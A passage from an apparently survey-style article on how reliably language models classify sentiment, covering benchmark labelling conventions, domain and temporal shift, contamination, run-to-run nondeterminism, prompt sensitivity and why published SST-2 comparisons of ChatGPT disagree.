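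Class mix may also be the wrong explanation for differences between datasets. *Sentiment Analysis in Software Engineering* (2025) found that a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and BERT-type encoders performed about equally on GitHub and Jira comments, while BERT did better on Stack Overflow, and attributed this to GitHub and Jira being balanced. But the Jira set in the table has more than twice as many negative comments as positive ones. If both studies used the same comments, the missing neutral class may explain more than balance does.

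### When the labels record something else

The Financial PhraseBank's labels reflect how an investor would view the news, not the writer's attitude. For their own classifier, Malo and colleagues compiled a dictionary that marks some concepts, such as operating profit, as good when they rise and others, such as liabilities, as bad. From an investor's view, a matter-of-fact report that liabilities rose is negative, but a test of the writer's attitude would label it neutral. A model that correctly identifies the writer's attitude can therefore lose points on the PhraseBank.

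The labels also don't record what share prices did, as *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025) points out. In *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, Bisharat and Hean (2026) tested twelve sentiment tools against both the labels and share price movements. They used the 2,264 PhraseBank sentences on which all annotators agreed, and 221 earnings announcements by 15 large US companies from 2022 to mid-2026.

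| Tool | Type | PhraseBank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Loughran-McDonald | Financial word list | 64.3% |
| Gemma 3 (1B) | Language model, zero-shot | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | Language model, zero-shot | 82.3% |
| Mistral (7B) | Language model, zero-shot | 88.7% |
| FinBERT-Tone | Encoder, not trained on the PhraseBank | 91.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B) | Language model, zero-shot | 92.1% |
| RoBERTa-Large-Financial | Encoder, fine-tuned on the PhraseBank | 99.9% |

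Training on financial text did not alone give FinBERT-Tone a detectable advantage over Qwen. The encoder with a near-perfect score had trained on the benchmark, so it had learned the annotators' rules and probably many of the test sentences. Bisharat and Hean also tested Claude and found it comparable to the open models.

None of the twelve tools' scores for the announcements correlated significantly with the next day's share return, although several did with earnings surprises, the gap between a company's profit and analysts' forecasts. Some features of the study weaken this evidence against the tools. With 221 announcements, a correlation has to reach about 0.13 to be significant. Bisharat and Hean measured returns from the close on the day of the announcement, so if a company reported before the market opened, much of the reaction was already in the starting price. The texts were also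 company press releases, which are mostly upbeat, while the PhraseBank's news sentences are mostly neutral. Still, a user who wants to predict returns has no reason to prefer the tool with the highest PhraseBank score.

Even within the PhraseBank, the choice of sentences affects the score. *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026) reports 80.4% accuracy for Mistral 7B on the 4,846 sentences where at least half the annotators agreed. That is eight points below the table's figure for sentences where all of them agreed. The shares of positive, neutral and negative sentences are nearly the same in both sets, so they can't explain the difference. Some of it may come from different prompts or versions of Mistral. But in the same study, the accuracy of FinBERT, an encoder that needs no prompt, rose from 89.0% to 94.7% when the required agreement went from half to three quarters.

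Software engineering datasets have their own labelling conventions. One of Alfayez and Binkhonain's datasets merges positive and neutral into "non-negative". For another, they converted emotion labels, counting love and joy as positive and anger and sadness as negative, which left 201 of 400 messages. They traced most of the zero-shot errors to subjective annotation and to "polar facts", statements such as "the app crashes on start-up" that express no feeling but report something good or bad. They chose their generative model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, in May 2024, so its error rates are out of date. But a newer model would still have to predict whether the annotators counted a crash report as negative.

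### From Amazon reviews to tweets

The best-known test of sentiment models on unfamiliar text is part of BOSS, a benchmark that Yuan, Chen and colleagues presented in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (2023). They fine-tuned T5-large, which has under a billion parameters, on Amazon reviews sorted into three sentiment classes. They then tested it on other sentiment datasets and, on some of these, compared it with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had no such training. They also scored each dataset's similarity to the Amazon reviews by comparing averaged numerical representations of the texts, on a scale where 100 means identical.

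| Test set | Similarity to Amazon reviews | T5-large, fine-tuned on Amazon | GPT-3.5 Turbo, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 100 | 90.9% | 85.6% |
| DynaSent (deliberately difficult sentences) | 57 | 47.4% | 74.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 49 | 89.3% | not reported |
| IMDB film reviews | 37 | 92.7% | not reported |
| Stanford treebank sentences | 34 | 75.2% | 77.0% |
| SemEval tweets | 25 | 49.9% | 68.3% |

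T5 scored five points higher than the other model on Amazon reviews but 18 points lower on tweets, so a buyer who looked only at the reviews would have chosen the worse model for tweets. Both models are now old, but the reversal shows that a fine-tuned model's advantage can depend on the dataset that supplied its training labels.

The size of T5's drop is not typical, because Yuan and colleagues wanted a hard benchmark and favoured the datasets on which T5 did worst. They left out Yelp and IMDB, where it did about as well as on Amazon reviews. Similarity to Amazon reviews didn't predict T5's scores. IMDB's film reviews are less similar to them than DynaSent is, yet T5 scored 45 points higher on IMDB. IMDB has no neutral reviews, and DynaSent includes sentences that its makers created to fool a model.

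Yuan and colleagues also varied T5's size, the number of training examples and the length of training. Versions that did better on Amazon reviews also did better on the other datasets, but by less. Within one type of model, improvements on a benchmark can therefore carry over to other datasets even if the scores do not.

GPT-3.5 may have been trained on any of these datasets, so its smaller drops in score don't prove that it handles new text better. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and say the only confirmed shift for such a model is one in time, tested on texts published after its training data ends.

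### Tweets from 2016, 2018 and 2021

A 2023 competition called LongEval tried to isolate the effect of time. *Extended Overview of the CLEF-2023 LongEval Lab* (Alkhalifa, Bilal and colleagues, 2023) describes its three test sets of 908 tweets each, from 2016, 2018 and 2021. The organisers collected all three sets the same way, sampled evenly across months and tweet lengths, and paid five crowd workers to label each tweet. Competitors trained their models on about 50,000 tweets from 2014 to 2016 that had been automatically labelled positive or negative.

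The organisers measured the relative performance drop, (later F1 − 2016 F1) / 2016 F1, using macro-F1. Their own baseline, the encoder RoBERTa, fell from 0.746 in 2016 to 0.655 in 2021, a drop of 12.2%. The system with the smallest drop, 2.4%, scored 0.50 in 2016 and 0.49 in 2021. Both scores are close to guessing, and guessing doesn't get worse over time, so a small relative drop is useful only if the first score was good.

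*The Temporal Persistence of Generative Language Models in Sentiment Analysis*, by the winning team, Medina-Alias and Şimşek (2023), gives results for several models, including GPT-3 with and without examples in the prompt. The first column of scores comes from 1,344 practice tweets, also from 2016.

| Model | 2016, practice | 2016, test | 2018, test | 2021, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.788 | 0.727 | 0.670 | 0.687 |
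| T5, fine-tuned | 0.791 | 0.738 | 0.674 | 0.697 |
| GPT-3 (1.3 billion parameters), fine-tuned | 0.823 | 0.720 | 0.682 | 0.675 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion), few-shot | 0.746 | 0.728 | 0.664 | 0.656 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion), zero-shot | 0.718 | 0.706 | 0.632 | 0.647 |

According to the organisers, the practice tweets had automatic labels, like the training data, while people labelled the test tweets. (Medina-Alias and Şimşek describe both as human labels.) The fine-tuned models scored 5 to 10 points lower on the test tweets than on practice tweets from the same year, and the prompted models less than 2 points lower. The organisers suspect that teams had adjusted their systems too closely to the practice tweets. The change of labelling method would also produce this pattern, because only the fine-tuned models had learned the automatic labels. The fine-tuned models' drop was about as large as the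 drop over two to five years.

Every model did worse on the 2018 tweets than on the 2016 ones. The simplest explanation is that the 2018 sample was harder or its labels less reliable. All five workers agreed on only 8.5% of the tweets in the project. Changes in language are probably not the cause, since three of the five models did better on the 2021 tweets than on the 2018 ones. GPT-3's zero-shot score also fell more than any fine-tuned model's, even though GPT-3 had no training on the 2016 tweets in particular and its general training data covered 2018. GPT-3 sometimes answered "neutral", which the test did not allow.

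The size of the drop also varies between models of the same type. The score of the RoBERTa that Medina-Alias and Şimşek trained fell by 5.5% between 2016 and 2021, less than half as much as that of the organisers' RoBERTa. Chance alone could move the difference between two samples of this size by about four points either way.

*Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) reports larger drops in accuracy, of up to 23.4% on posts about COVID-19 and up to 15.6% on posts about elections. Major events also change what people post about and the mix of feelings they express, so the passage of time alone may not explain these drops.

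For current models, the best evidence on how scores change with the date of the text comes from tasks other than sentiment analysis. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) found that two GPT-5.6 models scored higher on newer text when answering questions about news but lower when predicting citations in scientific papers, so newer text is not always harder. Across 19 open models and 12 dated datasets, none of them about sentiment, predicting the next year's score from the most recent year's gave an average error about a third smaller than predicting it from the average of all earlier years. A benchmark that pools a decade of tweets into one score leaves out the yearly scores needed for such a prediction.

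### Other languages

A lower score in another language can result from disagreement among the people who labelled the texts. In the 13-language Twitter study described earlier, annotators agreed far less often on German tweets than on English ones, so a classifier's lower score in German is weak evidence that the language itself is harder to classify. Removing disputed texts raises scores. The Nepali benchmark excludes them, which probably helps explain why Claude scored so much higher on it than GPT-5 did on another three-label test in a language with few digital resources.

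A fairer comparison would use the same texts in both languages. Native readers would label the originals and the translations separately to check that the translators had preserved the sentiment. This would keep the subject and class mix the same, but translated text is often plainer than what people write themselves, so the test could miss local slang and irony.

### Shift or contamination?

If a model scores 95% on a well-known test and 90% on newer texts, the drop could come from domain shift, contamination of the older test, or both, and the two scores alone can't show how much each contributed.

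Testing a model on three sets of texts could separate the effect of having seen the benchmark from the effect of newer texts. The first set would be the published test items. The second would come from the same source and years but never have been part of a benchmark. The third would date from after the model's training data ended and be collected by the same procedure as the original test. The same annotators would label all three sets, shuffled together, under the original instructions, and each set would have the same class mix. If the model scored 95%, 93% and 90% on the three sets, having seen the benchmark would account for about two points of the drop and the newer texts for about three.

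For film reviews, the second set needs care because the model's training data may include those reviews and their star ratings from the web. Adding an older model whose training data ended before the benchmark came out would help, since that data can't include the published test. Each set would need about 2,200 texts to detect the two-point difference reliably.

LongEval follows part of this design because it collected and labelled texts the same way across years, but it could not compare published with unpublished texts. Thomas and colleagues removed differences in difficulty another way. They trained a separate small model on each year's web text, then compared its errors on text from another year with those of a model trained on that other year. Both models were tested on the same text, so its difficulty could not explain the gap between them. The gap was larger when the years were further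 apart, and larger when a model trained on earlier text was tested on later text than the reverse. They measured this on word prediction, so the size of the effect on sentiment labels is unknown.

### Labelling one's own texts

Stoltz and colleagues recommend that researchers test the whole process, not just the model, on their own labelled texts. This would catch faults such as the deleted vowel signs in the Nepali test. The advice is sound, but a few dozen texts are too few to choose between two good models.

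A user needs roughly 385 labelled texts to measure a model's accuracy to within three percentage points when that accuracy is about 90%. The number needed to detect a three-point difference between two models depends on d, the share of texts that exactly one of them gets right. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, it is about 7.85 × d / 0.03².

| Share of texts that only one model gets right | Texts needed | Texts that only one model gets right |
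|---|---|---|
| 5% | 430 | 22 |
| 10% | 870 | 87 |
| 20% | 1,740 | 348 |

If a person takes 15 seconds per text, labeling 870 texts takes about three and a half hours. Having three annotators label every text would take 11 hours in total, which costs about $110 at $10 an hour, or $1,100 for specialists at $100 an hour. Wrong labels raise the number of texts needed. With two classes and 5% of labels wrong at random, a true difference of three points shrinks to 2.7, and detecting it takes about 1,070 texts instead of 870.

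Comparing two models takes less labeling. The user can run both on all 870 texts and label only the ones the models disagree about, since the rest don't affect the difference in accuracy. With two classes, that is about 87 texts, or 22 minutes of work for each annotator. The annotators should not see which model gave which answer. This method shows which model is better but not how accurate either one is, so it suits a buyer more than someone estimating the share of unhappy customers.

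Testing a model on a rare class takes a larger sample. If 5% of messages are complaints, a random sample of 870 contains about 44, and if a model catches 80% of them, the margin of error on that figure is 12 points. Adding more suspected complaints to the sample helps, as long as the user then corrects for the changed proportions of the classes.

For someone who classifies a few hundred texts once, labelling them all by hand may take less time than comparing models properly. A company that classifies a million messages a year would mislabel 30,000 more of them with a model that is three percentage points less accurate, so it is worth spending a day labelling messages to compare models. The company would need to repeat the comparison with recent messages from time to time.

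## Does the same model give the same answer twice?

A model usually gives the same answer twice if the answer is a single sentiment label and the user has turned off random word choice. In the largest test on financial text, two runs of GPT-4o-mini gave the same label to more than 97% of texts on average. Changing the prompt, the scoring rule or the model version can alter far more labels than rerunning the same test.

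### How a model picks its next word

A language model writes one token at a time. It first computes a number, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the formula that turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = e^(y_i/T) / Σ_j e^(y_j/T)

Here y_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities.

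Suppose a model has to choose between "positive", with a logit of 2, and "negative", with a logit of 1, and every other token is too unlikely to matter.

| Temperature | Probability of "positive" | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 79% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 98.7% |

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest logit, which here is always "positive". Lowering the temperature never changes which label is most likely, so if the review is really negative, a model at temperature zero gets it wrong every time.

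The effect of temperature depends on the gap between the logits. With logits of 2.00 and 1.99, the probability of "positive" is only 51% even at a temperature of 0.2.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two models that grade other models' answers and measured how often their verdicts flipped between repeated trials. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. On one of the 29 questions, GPT-4.1-mini still had a flip rate of 50%.

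### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which reported that the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gave exactly the same result every time. The paper rejected the view of many engineers that chips cause the changing order because they run thousands of calculations in parallel, which may finish in a different sequence each time.

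Thinking Machines traced the variation to other people's requests. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and to save time, its software splits up the sums differently for large and small batches. The number of other users therefore changes the order in which numbers are added. This can shift the logits slightly, which can change the label if "positive" and "neutral" are nearly tied. The server would repeat its answers exactly if it received the same set of requests, but no single user controls that.

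To see how often this happens, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 responses were the same. The fix slowed the server, which took 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a separate speed test.

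A sentiment label is only one or a few tokens long, so two runs have few chances to diverge. They have more chances when the model writes out its reasoning before giving the label.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) looks for the same effect in token probabilities. It runs a question 50 times alongside randomly chosen others and records how much each token's probability changes. For a sentiment test, this could reveal that a label is close to changing even though every run so far has returned the same one.

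Sometimes the input changes without the user noticing. Some systems insert the current date into hidden instructions ahead of the user's prompt, so the same test has a different input on Tuesday than on Monday. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that repeated runs gave identical outputs once that date was fixed.

### One restaurant review, rated 100 times

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues asked GPT-4o 100 times to rate the same TripAdvisor restaurant review from 0 (entirely negative) to 1 (entirely positive). The ratings ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, which they describe as a swing from negative to positive.

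The experiment used one review and one model, and its description doesn't state the temperature. At a temperature well above zero, the formula predicts some spread. Numbers also vary more easily than labels. Ratings of 0.4 and 0.6 count as different answers, but a model choosing among three labels might call the review neutral both times.

Their other experiment compared a model's labels with its numerical scores, using Mixtral 8x22B and the reviews of a single London restaurant. The labels and scores came from separate prompts, so the contradictions between them could come from the wording as easily as from randomness. The experiment still shows that a user can't safely convert a model's scores into labels, or compare one study's scores with another's labels.

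### Ten runs on exam questions

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also cite experiments by Atil and colleagues as evidence about sentiment classification, but none of the eight tasks in those experiments involves sentiment. Four come from a set of reasoning puzzles and four from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Atil and colleagues ran five models ten times on each task, with the temperature at zero and the random seed fixed. The table shows GPT-4o's results when the prompt included a few worked examples.

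| Task | Options | Same answer in all ten runs | Same text in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a path end where it started? | 2 | 99.6% | 46.0% |
| Order of three objects | 3 | 99.6% | 36.8% |
| Humorous edits of band and film names | 4 | 95.2% | 0% |
| Professional accounting | 4 | 66.7% | 4.6% |
| College mathematics | 4 | 50.0% | 0% |

GPT-4o often changed its wording but kept its answer. The first task is closest in form to a test such as SST-2 because it has only two possible answers. GPT-4o was almost perfectly consistent on this task when given the examples, but its consistency fell to 91.6% without them. Mixtral's consistency was only 84.8% with the examples.

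Across all the tasks, models that wrote longer outputs were less consistent from run to run. Llama 3 8B gave identical outputs each time when Atil and colleagues ran it on their own machines without the usual speed-ups. Both results fit Thinking Machines' explanation.

Atil and colleagues report differences in accuracy of up to 15% between runs. The gap of up to 70% in their abstract is between "best possible" and "worst possible" accuracy. The first counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and the second only if every run did. On college mathematics, Mixtral's best possible accuracy is 75% and its worst possible is 3%. No single run has to score near either figure, and the median run scored 31.5%.

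### Fifty runs on financial text

The most useful evidence on sentiment labels comes from Wang and Wang's *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models* (2025). They had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini label the sentiment of news sentences, annual reports and calls with investors. They repeated each test 50 times over 50 days at temperature zero, with a new random seed each time.

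On every kind of text, two runs of GPT-4o-mini agreed on more than 97.5% of labels on average. Fleiss' kappa across the runs was above 0.94 for both models. Finer distinctions were less stable. When GPT-4o-mini sorted US central bank statements into five classes, only 56% got the same label in all 50 runs.

If 2.5% of labels differ between two runs, about 22 of the 872 validation sentences in SST-2 get a different label. Some changes correct an error and others introduce one, so the accuracy of the two runs would typically differ by about half a percentage point. By comparison, the choice of test sentences gives a score of 95% a margin of error of 1.4 points. Variation between runs is therefore a small part of the uncertainty in a benchmark score, but if a company labeled a million messages twice, up to 25,000 labels could change.

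The news sentences came from the Financial PhraseBank, so Wang and Wang could check whether the models' labels varied between runs on sentences that had divided the human annotators. The labels barely varied, even on those sentences. On average, the most common label appeared in 98% to 99% of runs for sentences with full human agreement, and in 97% to 98% of runs for sentences without it. A model may therefore give the same label 50 times even when half of all readers would reject that label. This agrees with the weak link that Inoshita and colleagues found between how much a model's answers vary and how much readers' labels vary.

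Wang and Wang also found that taking the majority label of three to five runs removes much of the remaining inconsistency. If a model labels a text negative in 90% of runs, the majority of five runs will be negative 99% of the time. At 55% of runs, the majority will be negative only 59% of the time, so voting helps little when the model is almost evenly split between labels.

Results for sentiment may not hold for other subjective labels. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) had two models each check messages to therapists five times for ten patterns of biased thinking. At a temperature of 0.5, Fleiss' kappa was 0.78 for GPT-4 and about 0.63 for GPT-4o. Raising the temperature to 0.7 lowered those figures to about 0.72 and 0.53.

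### A steady score can hide changing answers

A model's total score can stay nearly the same while many of its individual answers change. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) had GPT-5.4 decide twice which of 1,131 records to keep for a literature review. The first run found 261 of the 316 relevant records and the second found 262, but the two runs disagreed about 94 records, 29 of them relevant.

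*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models repeat their answers by running multiple-choice exam questions ten times. A model counted as consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times.

| Model | Temperature | Questions answered consistently | Average accuracy | Standard deviation of accuracy between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
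| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 53% | 59.0% | 0.4 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0 | 11% | 42.8% | 0.6 points |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 79% | 64.5% | 0.2 points |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 50% | 61.6% | 0.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 98% | 80.5% | 0.1 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 94% | 80.5% | 0.1 points |

At a temperature of 1, Llama 3 8B Instruct answered only half of the questions consistently across ten runs, yet its accuracy barely changed from run to run. A tester who saw only the accuracy scores would conclude that the model was very stable.

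The larger models were much more consistent. But Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite research on sentiment that found larger models less stable on sarcasm and other subtle texts. Wang and Wang found no general rule, since GPT-4o-mini was more consistent than the older GPT-3.5-turbo on sentiment but less consistent on the central bank's statements.

For the same reason, a small spread in scores is only weak evidence of stable labels. *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025) ran its models five times at temperature zero, and the standard deviation of their scores never exceeded 0.008. This shows that the published score is repeatable, but not how many websites changed category between runs.

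### The prompt and its examples

The largest published swing in accuracy on a sentiment benchmark comes from *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), which tested a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters on SST-2. Each prompt contained four labelled examples followed by the sentence to classify. Changing the order of the examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

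They found that the model was biased towards labels that were common among the examples or came near the end. To correct for this, they measured its bias on a meaningless input such as "N/A" and adjusted its probabilities to offset it. This raised its accuracy and made the order of the examples matter less. The model had not been trained to follow instructions, so the 39-point swing is a poor guide to how much the accuracy of current models varies.

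Later research examined the wording of the prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues based their call for testing with many paraphrases on 20 models and 39 tasks. Wording may matter less for sentiment classification, since Zhang and colleagues found in 2023 that rewording prompts had less effect on labelling whole texts than on tasks that need a structured answer. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Krugmann and Hartmann in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 labelled sentiment more consistently when the prompt was explicit.

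*Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators* (2024) offers the most direct comparison of the effects of repeated runs, temperature and prompts, because it measures all three on the same task, labelling relations in financial documents. None of the three models it tested gave exactly the same labels every time. GPT-4's labels agreed closely across repeats and across two temperatures, while agreement for PaLM 2 and MPT, an open model, fell when the temperature changed. Changing the prompt had a larger effect and lowered agreement for all three models.

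### Is the scoring program to blame?

Hua and colleagues blame rigid scoring for much of this sensitivity. They tested seven models with 12 versions of each prompt. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual automatic scoring. When a second language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation across the 12 prompts was only half a point. (The paper also reports a range of 17 points for those scores, but with a standard deviation that small, 12 scores can span at most about 2.5 points.) The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent, with the average rank correlation between prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

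None of the six benchmarks tests sentiment, where the correct answer is usually one word. If a new prompt changes a model's answer from "positive" to "The tone is favourable", only the wording has changed, but if the answer becomes "neutral", the label has changed too. Any fair judge would have to score "positive" and "neutral" differently.

With one-word answers, their explanation covers only the answers the program can't extract a label from. Those answers can lower a score by at most their share of the test. In the Nepali benchmark that share was 0.6% to 3.3%, which is enough to reorder two models with close scores but far less than 65 points. For older models the share could be very large, as with the GPT-3 model that scored 0.3% on SST-2. Constrained decoding removes the problem by permitting only the listed labels.

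Some testers choose the permitted answer with the highest probability instead of reading the model's text. Hua and colleagues obtained the wide range for Gemma 2 this way. This method can mislead even when the permitted answers are single words. If the model was about to write "The sentiment is positive", the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the first word may be tiny and a poor guide to its judgement. Zhao and colleagues also used label probabilities, so some of their 39-point swing may have the same cause.

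Careful rules can work as well as a model judge. Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent forms of the same answer for a set of mathematics problems, and the ranking of models was almost equally steady under both methods (0.96). Recognising "Positive." and "positive" as the same label is much easier.

The paper's own human check also found some real sensitivity to the prompt. People judged answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, at least one prompt changed whether the answer was right, although average accuracy moved little.

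### When the company changes the model

Even with the same prompt and temperature, a model may label the same texts differently a month later because the company has updated it without changing its name. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's accuracy changed over time on tasks such as recognising prime numbers. *Jagged competencies* (2026) gave ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral the same prompts and texts over fifteen weeks and found that their consistency differed significantly.

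The 50-day test by Wang and Wang offers some reassurance about sentiment. Average agreement between runs of GPT-4o-mini was above 97.5%. If OpenAI had changed the model halfway through in a way that altered 10% of its labels, about half of all pairs of runs would have compared the old version with the new one, so average agreement could not have been higher than about 95%. The result therefore rules out a change that large at that point, but not a smaller one or one at another time.

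An announced change of model can affect results more than rerunning the same model dozens of times. Wang and Wang had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini pick out the forward-looking statements in annual reports. GPT-4o-mini gave 96% of the sentences the same label in all 50 runs, but it marked 24.3% of sentences as forward-looking, compared with 17.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. It also labelled more of every kind of text positive than the older model did. A company that switched to the newer model could mistake the difference for an improvement in its customers' mood.

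### Which source of variation is largest?

The table orders the measurements roughly by size. They use different units and different tasks, so neighbouring rows could easily change places.

| Source of variation | Measured effect | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt, with rigid scoring | Accuracy from 25% to 90% | Science questions, Gemma 2 |
| Order of the examples | Accuracy from 54% to 93% | SST-2, a small GPT-3 model |
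| Rewording the prompt, with human scoring | 27% of questions right with some prompts and wrong with others | Six question sets, two models |
| Repeating the run at temperature zero | Accuracy differs by up to 15% | Exam questions and puzzles, five models |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 13% to 14% of verdicts flip, against 3% to 8% at zero | Grading answers, two small GPT models |
| Switching to a newer model | Share of one class rises by 6.5 points | Forward-looking statements, two GPT models |
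| Repeating a sentiment label at temperature zero | Less than 2.5% of labels differ | Financial text, GPT-4o-mini |

Variation between repeated runs is probably the smallest of these problems for a model that returns a single sentiment label at temperature zero. The financial annotation study found that prompts mattered more than repeats, and Wang and Wang's results suggest that changing the model does too. Neither study compares prompts with model versions, so it is unclear which of those matters more.

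Only two rows come from sentiment tests, one of a model from 2020 and the other of an inexpensive model from 2024 that labelled financial text. Neither test measures how many labels a current model would change on film reviews or tweets if a tester reworded the instruction, or how consistent the labels are when the model reasons at length first.

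## Why published comparisons of models disagree

Published comparisons disagree mostly because research teams use different test texts, allow different labels, handle unusable answers differently and compare different sets of models. Any of these choices can change a score by more than the gap between two good models, and papers often don't report all of them.

### Four tests of ChatGPT on SST-2

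In 2023, four teams measured ChatGPT's zero-shot accuracy on the two-label dataset SST-2: Zhang and colleagues; Wang, Xie and colleagues, in *Is ChatGPT a Good Sentiment Analyzer?*; Qin, Zhang and colleagues, in *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?*; and Zhong, Ding and colleagues, in *Can ChatGPT Understand Too?*. None of the teams reports repeating the zero-shot test.

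| Team | Test sentences | ChatGPT version | How a reply became a label | ChatGPT | Fine-tuned rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 500 of the 1,821 test sentences | May 2023 | Prompt demands the label only | 93.6% | T5-large, 93.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | All 872 validation sentences | March 2023 | Researchers read the replies | 93.1% | BERT-base, 95.5% |
| Qin and colleagues | All 872 validation sentences | June 2023 | Prompt demands "positive" or "negative", but some replies were neither | 93.7% | T5-11B, 97.5% |
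| Zhong and colleagues | 50 validation sentences, 25 per class | January 2023 | Not described | 92.0% | BERT-base, 88.0% |

Zhong and colleagues put ChatGPT four points above a fine-tuned encoder, BERT-base, while Wang and colleagues put it more than two points below. Their scores for ChatGPT itself are within two points of each other, even though they used different sentences, prompts and versions of ChatGPT.

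The four-point lead is a difference of two sentences, 46 correct out of 50 against 44. On a test this small, each score has a margin of error of seven to nine points. When Zhong and colleagues added five examples to the prompt, ChatGPT scored 98% and beat the best encoder by one sentence.

BERT's lead in the other study is less likely to be due to chance. ChatGPT got 60 of the 872 sentences wrong, and BERT got about 40 wrong on average over three training runs. Even if the two never made the same mistake, the margin of error for the difference would be about 2.2 points, just under the 2.35 points observed. But the lead disappears on the sentences that contain a negation, such as "never", where Wang and colleagues found that both models scored 90.7%.

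The two BERT models probably also differed in quality. A model as accurate as Wang and colleagues' would get six or more of 50 sentences wrong only about 2.5% of the time.

Text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, scored 92.8% in Zhang and colleagues' test and 88.8% in Qin and colleagues' test. That is a gap of four points, and sampling error would rarely produce one of more than three. Qin and colleagues report that both this model and ChatGPT sometimes answered "neutral" or "mixed" despite the instruction, which lowered their scores. ChatGPT's lead over the older model is therefore 0.8 points in one paper and 4.9 in the other.

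### Neutral answers and missing ones

Allowing a "neutral" label can affect a benchmark score more than the choice of model does. In *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?*, Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label about 150,000 sentences and phrases from the Stanford treebank as positive, negative or neutral. Their counts imply that its labels matched the human readers' labels in 71% of cases.

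The readers rated 92,549 of these texts positive or negative, and GPT-4o labeled about a quarter of those neutral. GPT-4o's accuracy is 72% if a tester counts these neutral answers as wrong and 96% if the tester leaves them out. Without a neutral option in the prompt, GPT-4o would have had to choose positive or negative, and the experiment can't show how often that choice would have been right. The prompt also included instructions to ignore context and make no assumptions, which may have encouraged neutral answers.

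Accuracy also depends on how the tester counts refusals and answers without a usable label. Suppose a model labels 920 of 1,000 texts correctly and 50 wrongly, and gives no usable label for the other 30. Its accuracy is 92.0% if the 30 count as errors and 94.8% if the tester drops them. If there are two possible labels and the tester assigns one at random to each of the 30, accuracy would be about 93.5%. Dropping texts without a usable label favours a model that declines to label difficult ones.

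In an extreme case, *Zero is Not Hero Yet* (2023) reports an F1 score of zero on financial sentiment for H2O, an open model with 12 billion parameters. None of its answers contained a label. On the same test, ChatGPT scored 0.89 and a fine-tuned encoder scored 0.97. H2O's score reflects its failure to follow the instruction and does not measure whether it could recognise sentiment.

A person reading a model's reply can often find a label that a program would miss. Wang and colleagues read ChatGPT's replies themselves. On a harder task, identifying each aspect of a laptop that a review mentions and the sentiment toward it, they also accepted answers they judged reasonable. For "Runs real quick", the reference was "Runs, positive" and ChatGPT answered "Speed, positive". Accepting such answers raised ChatGPT's F1 score from 49 to 73. They did not reassess the encoder's answers in this way, and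 they concede that this may be unfair to it.

### One text per request or many

Putting many texts in one request is cheaper, because the user sends the instruction only once. But the model's earlier labels then become part of the input for the next one. The small GPT-3 model described in the previous section was biased towards labels near the end of its prompt, so after a run of negative reviews, a model might be more likely to label the next review "negative".

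A model can also skip a text in a long list, which shifts every later label by one place. In the SemEval-2017 test set, 48% of the tweets are neutral, 32% negative and 19% positive. If a model used the labels in those proportions, the shifted labels would be right about 38% of the time. A tester can prevent this by numbering the texts and requiring the number beside each label. The four SST-2 teams' published prompts each contain one sentence, so listing several texts in one prompt does not explain their disagreement.

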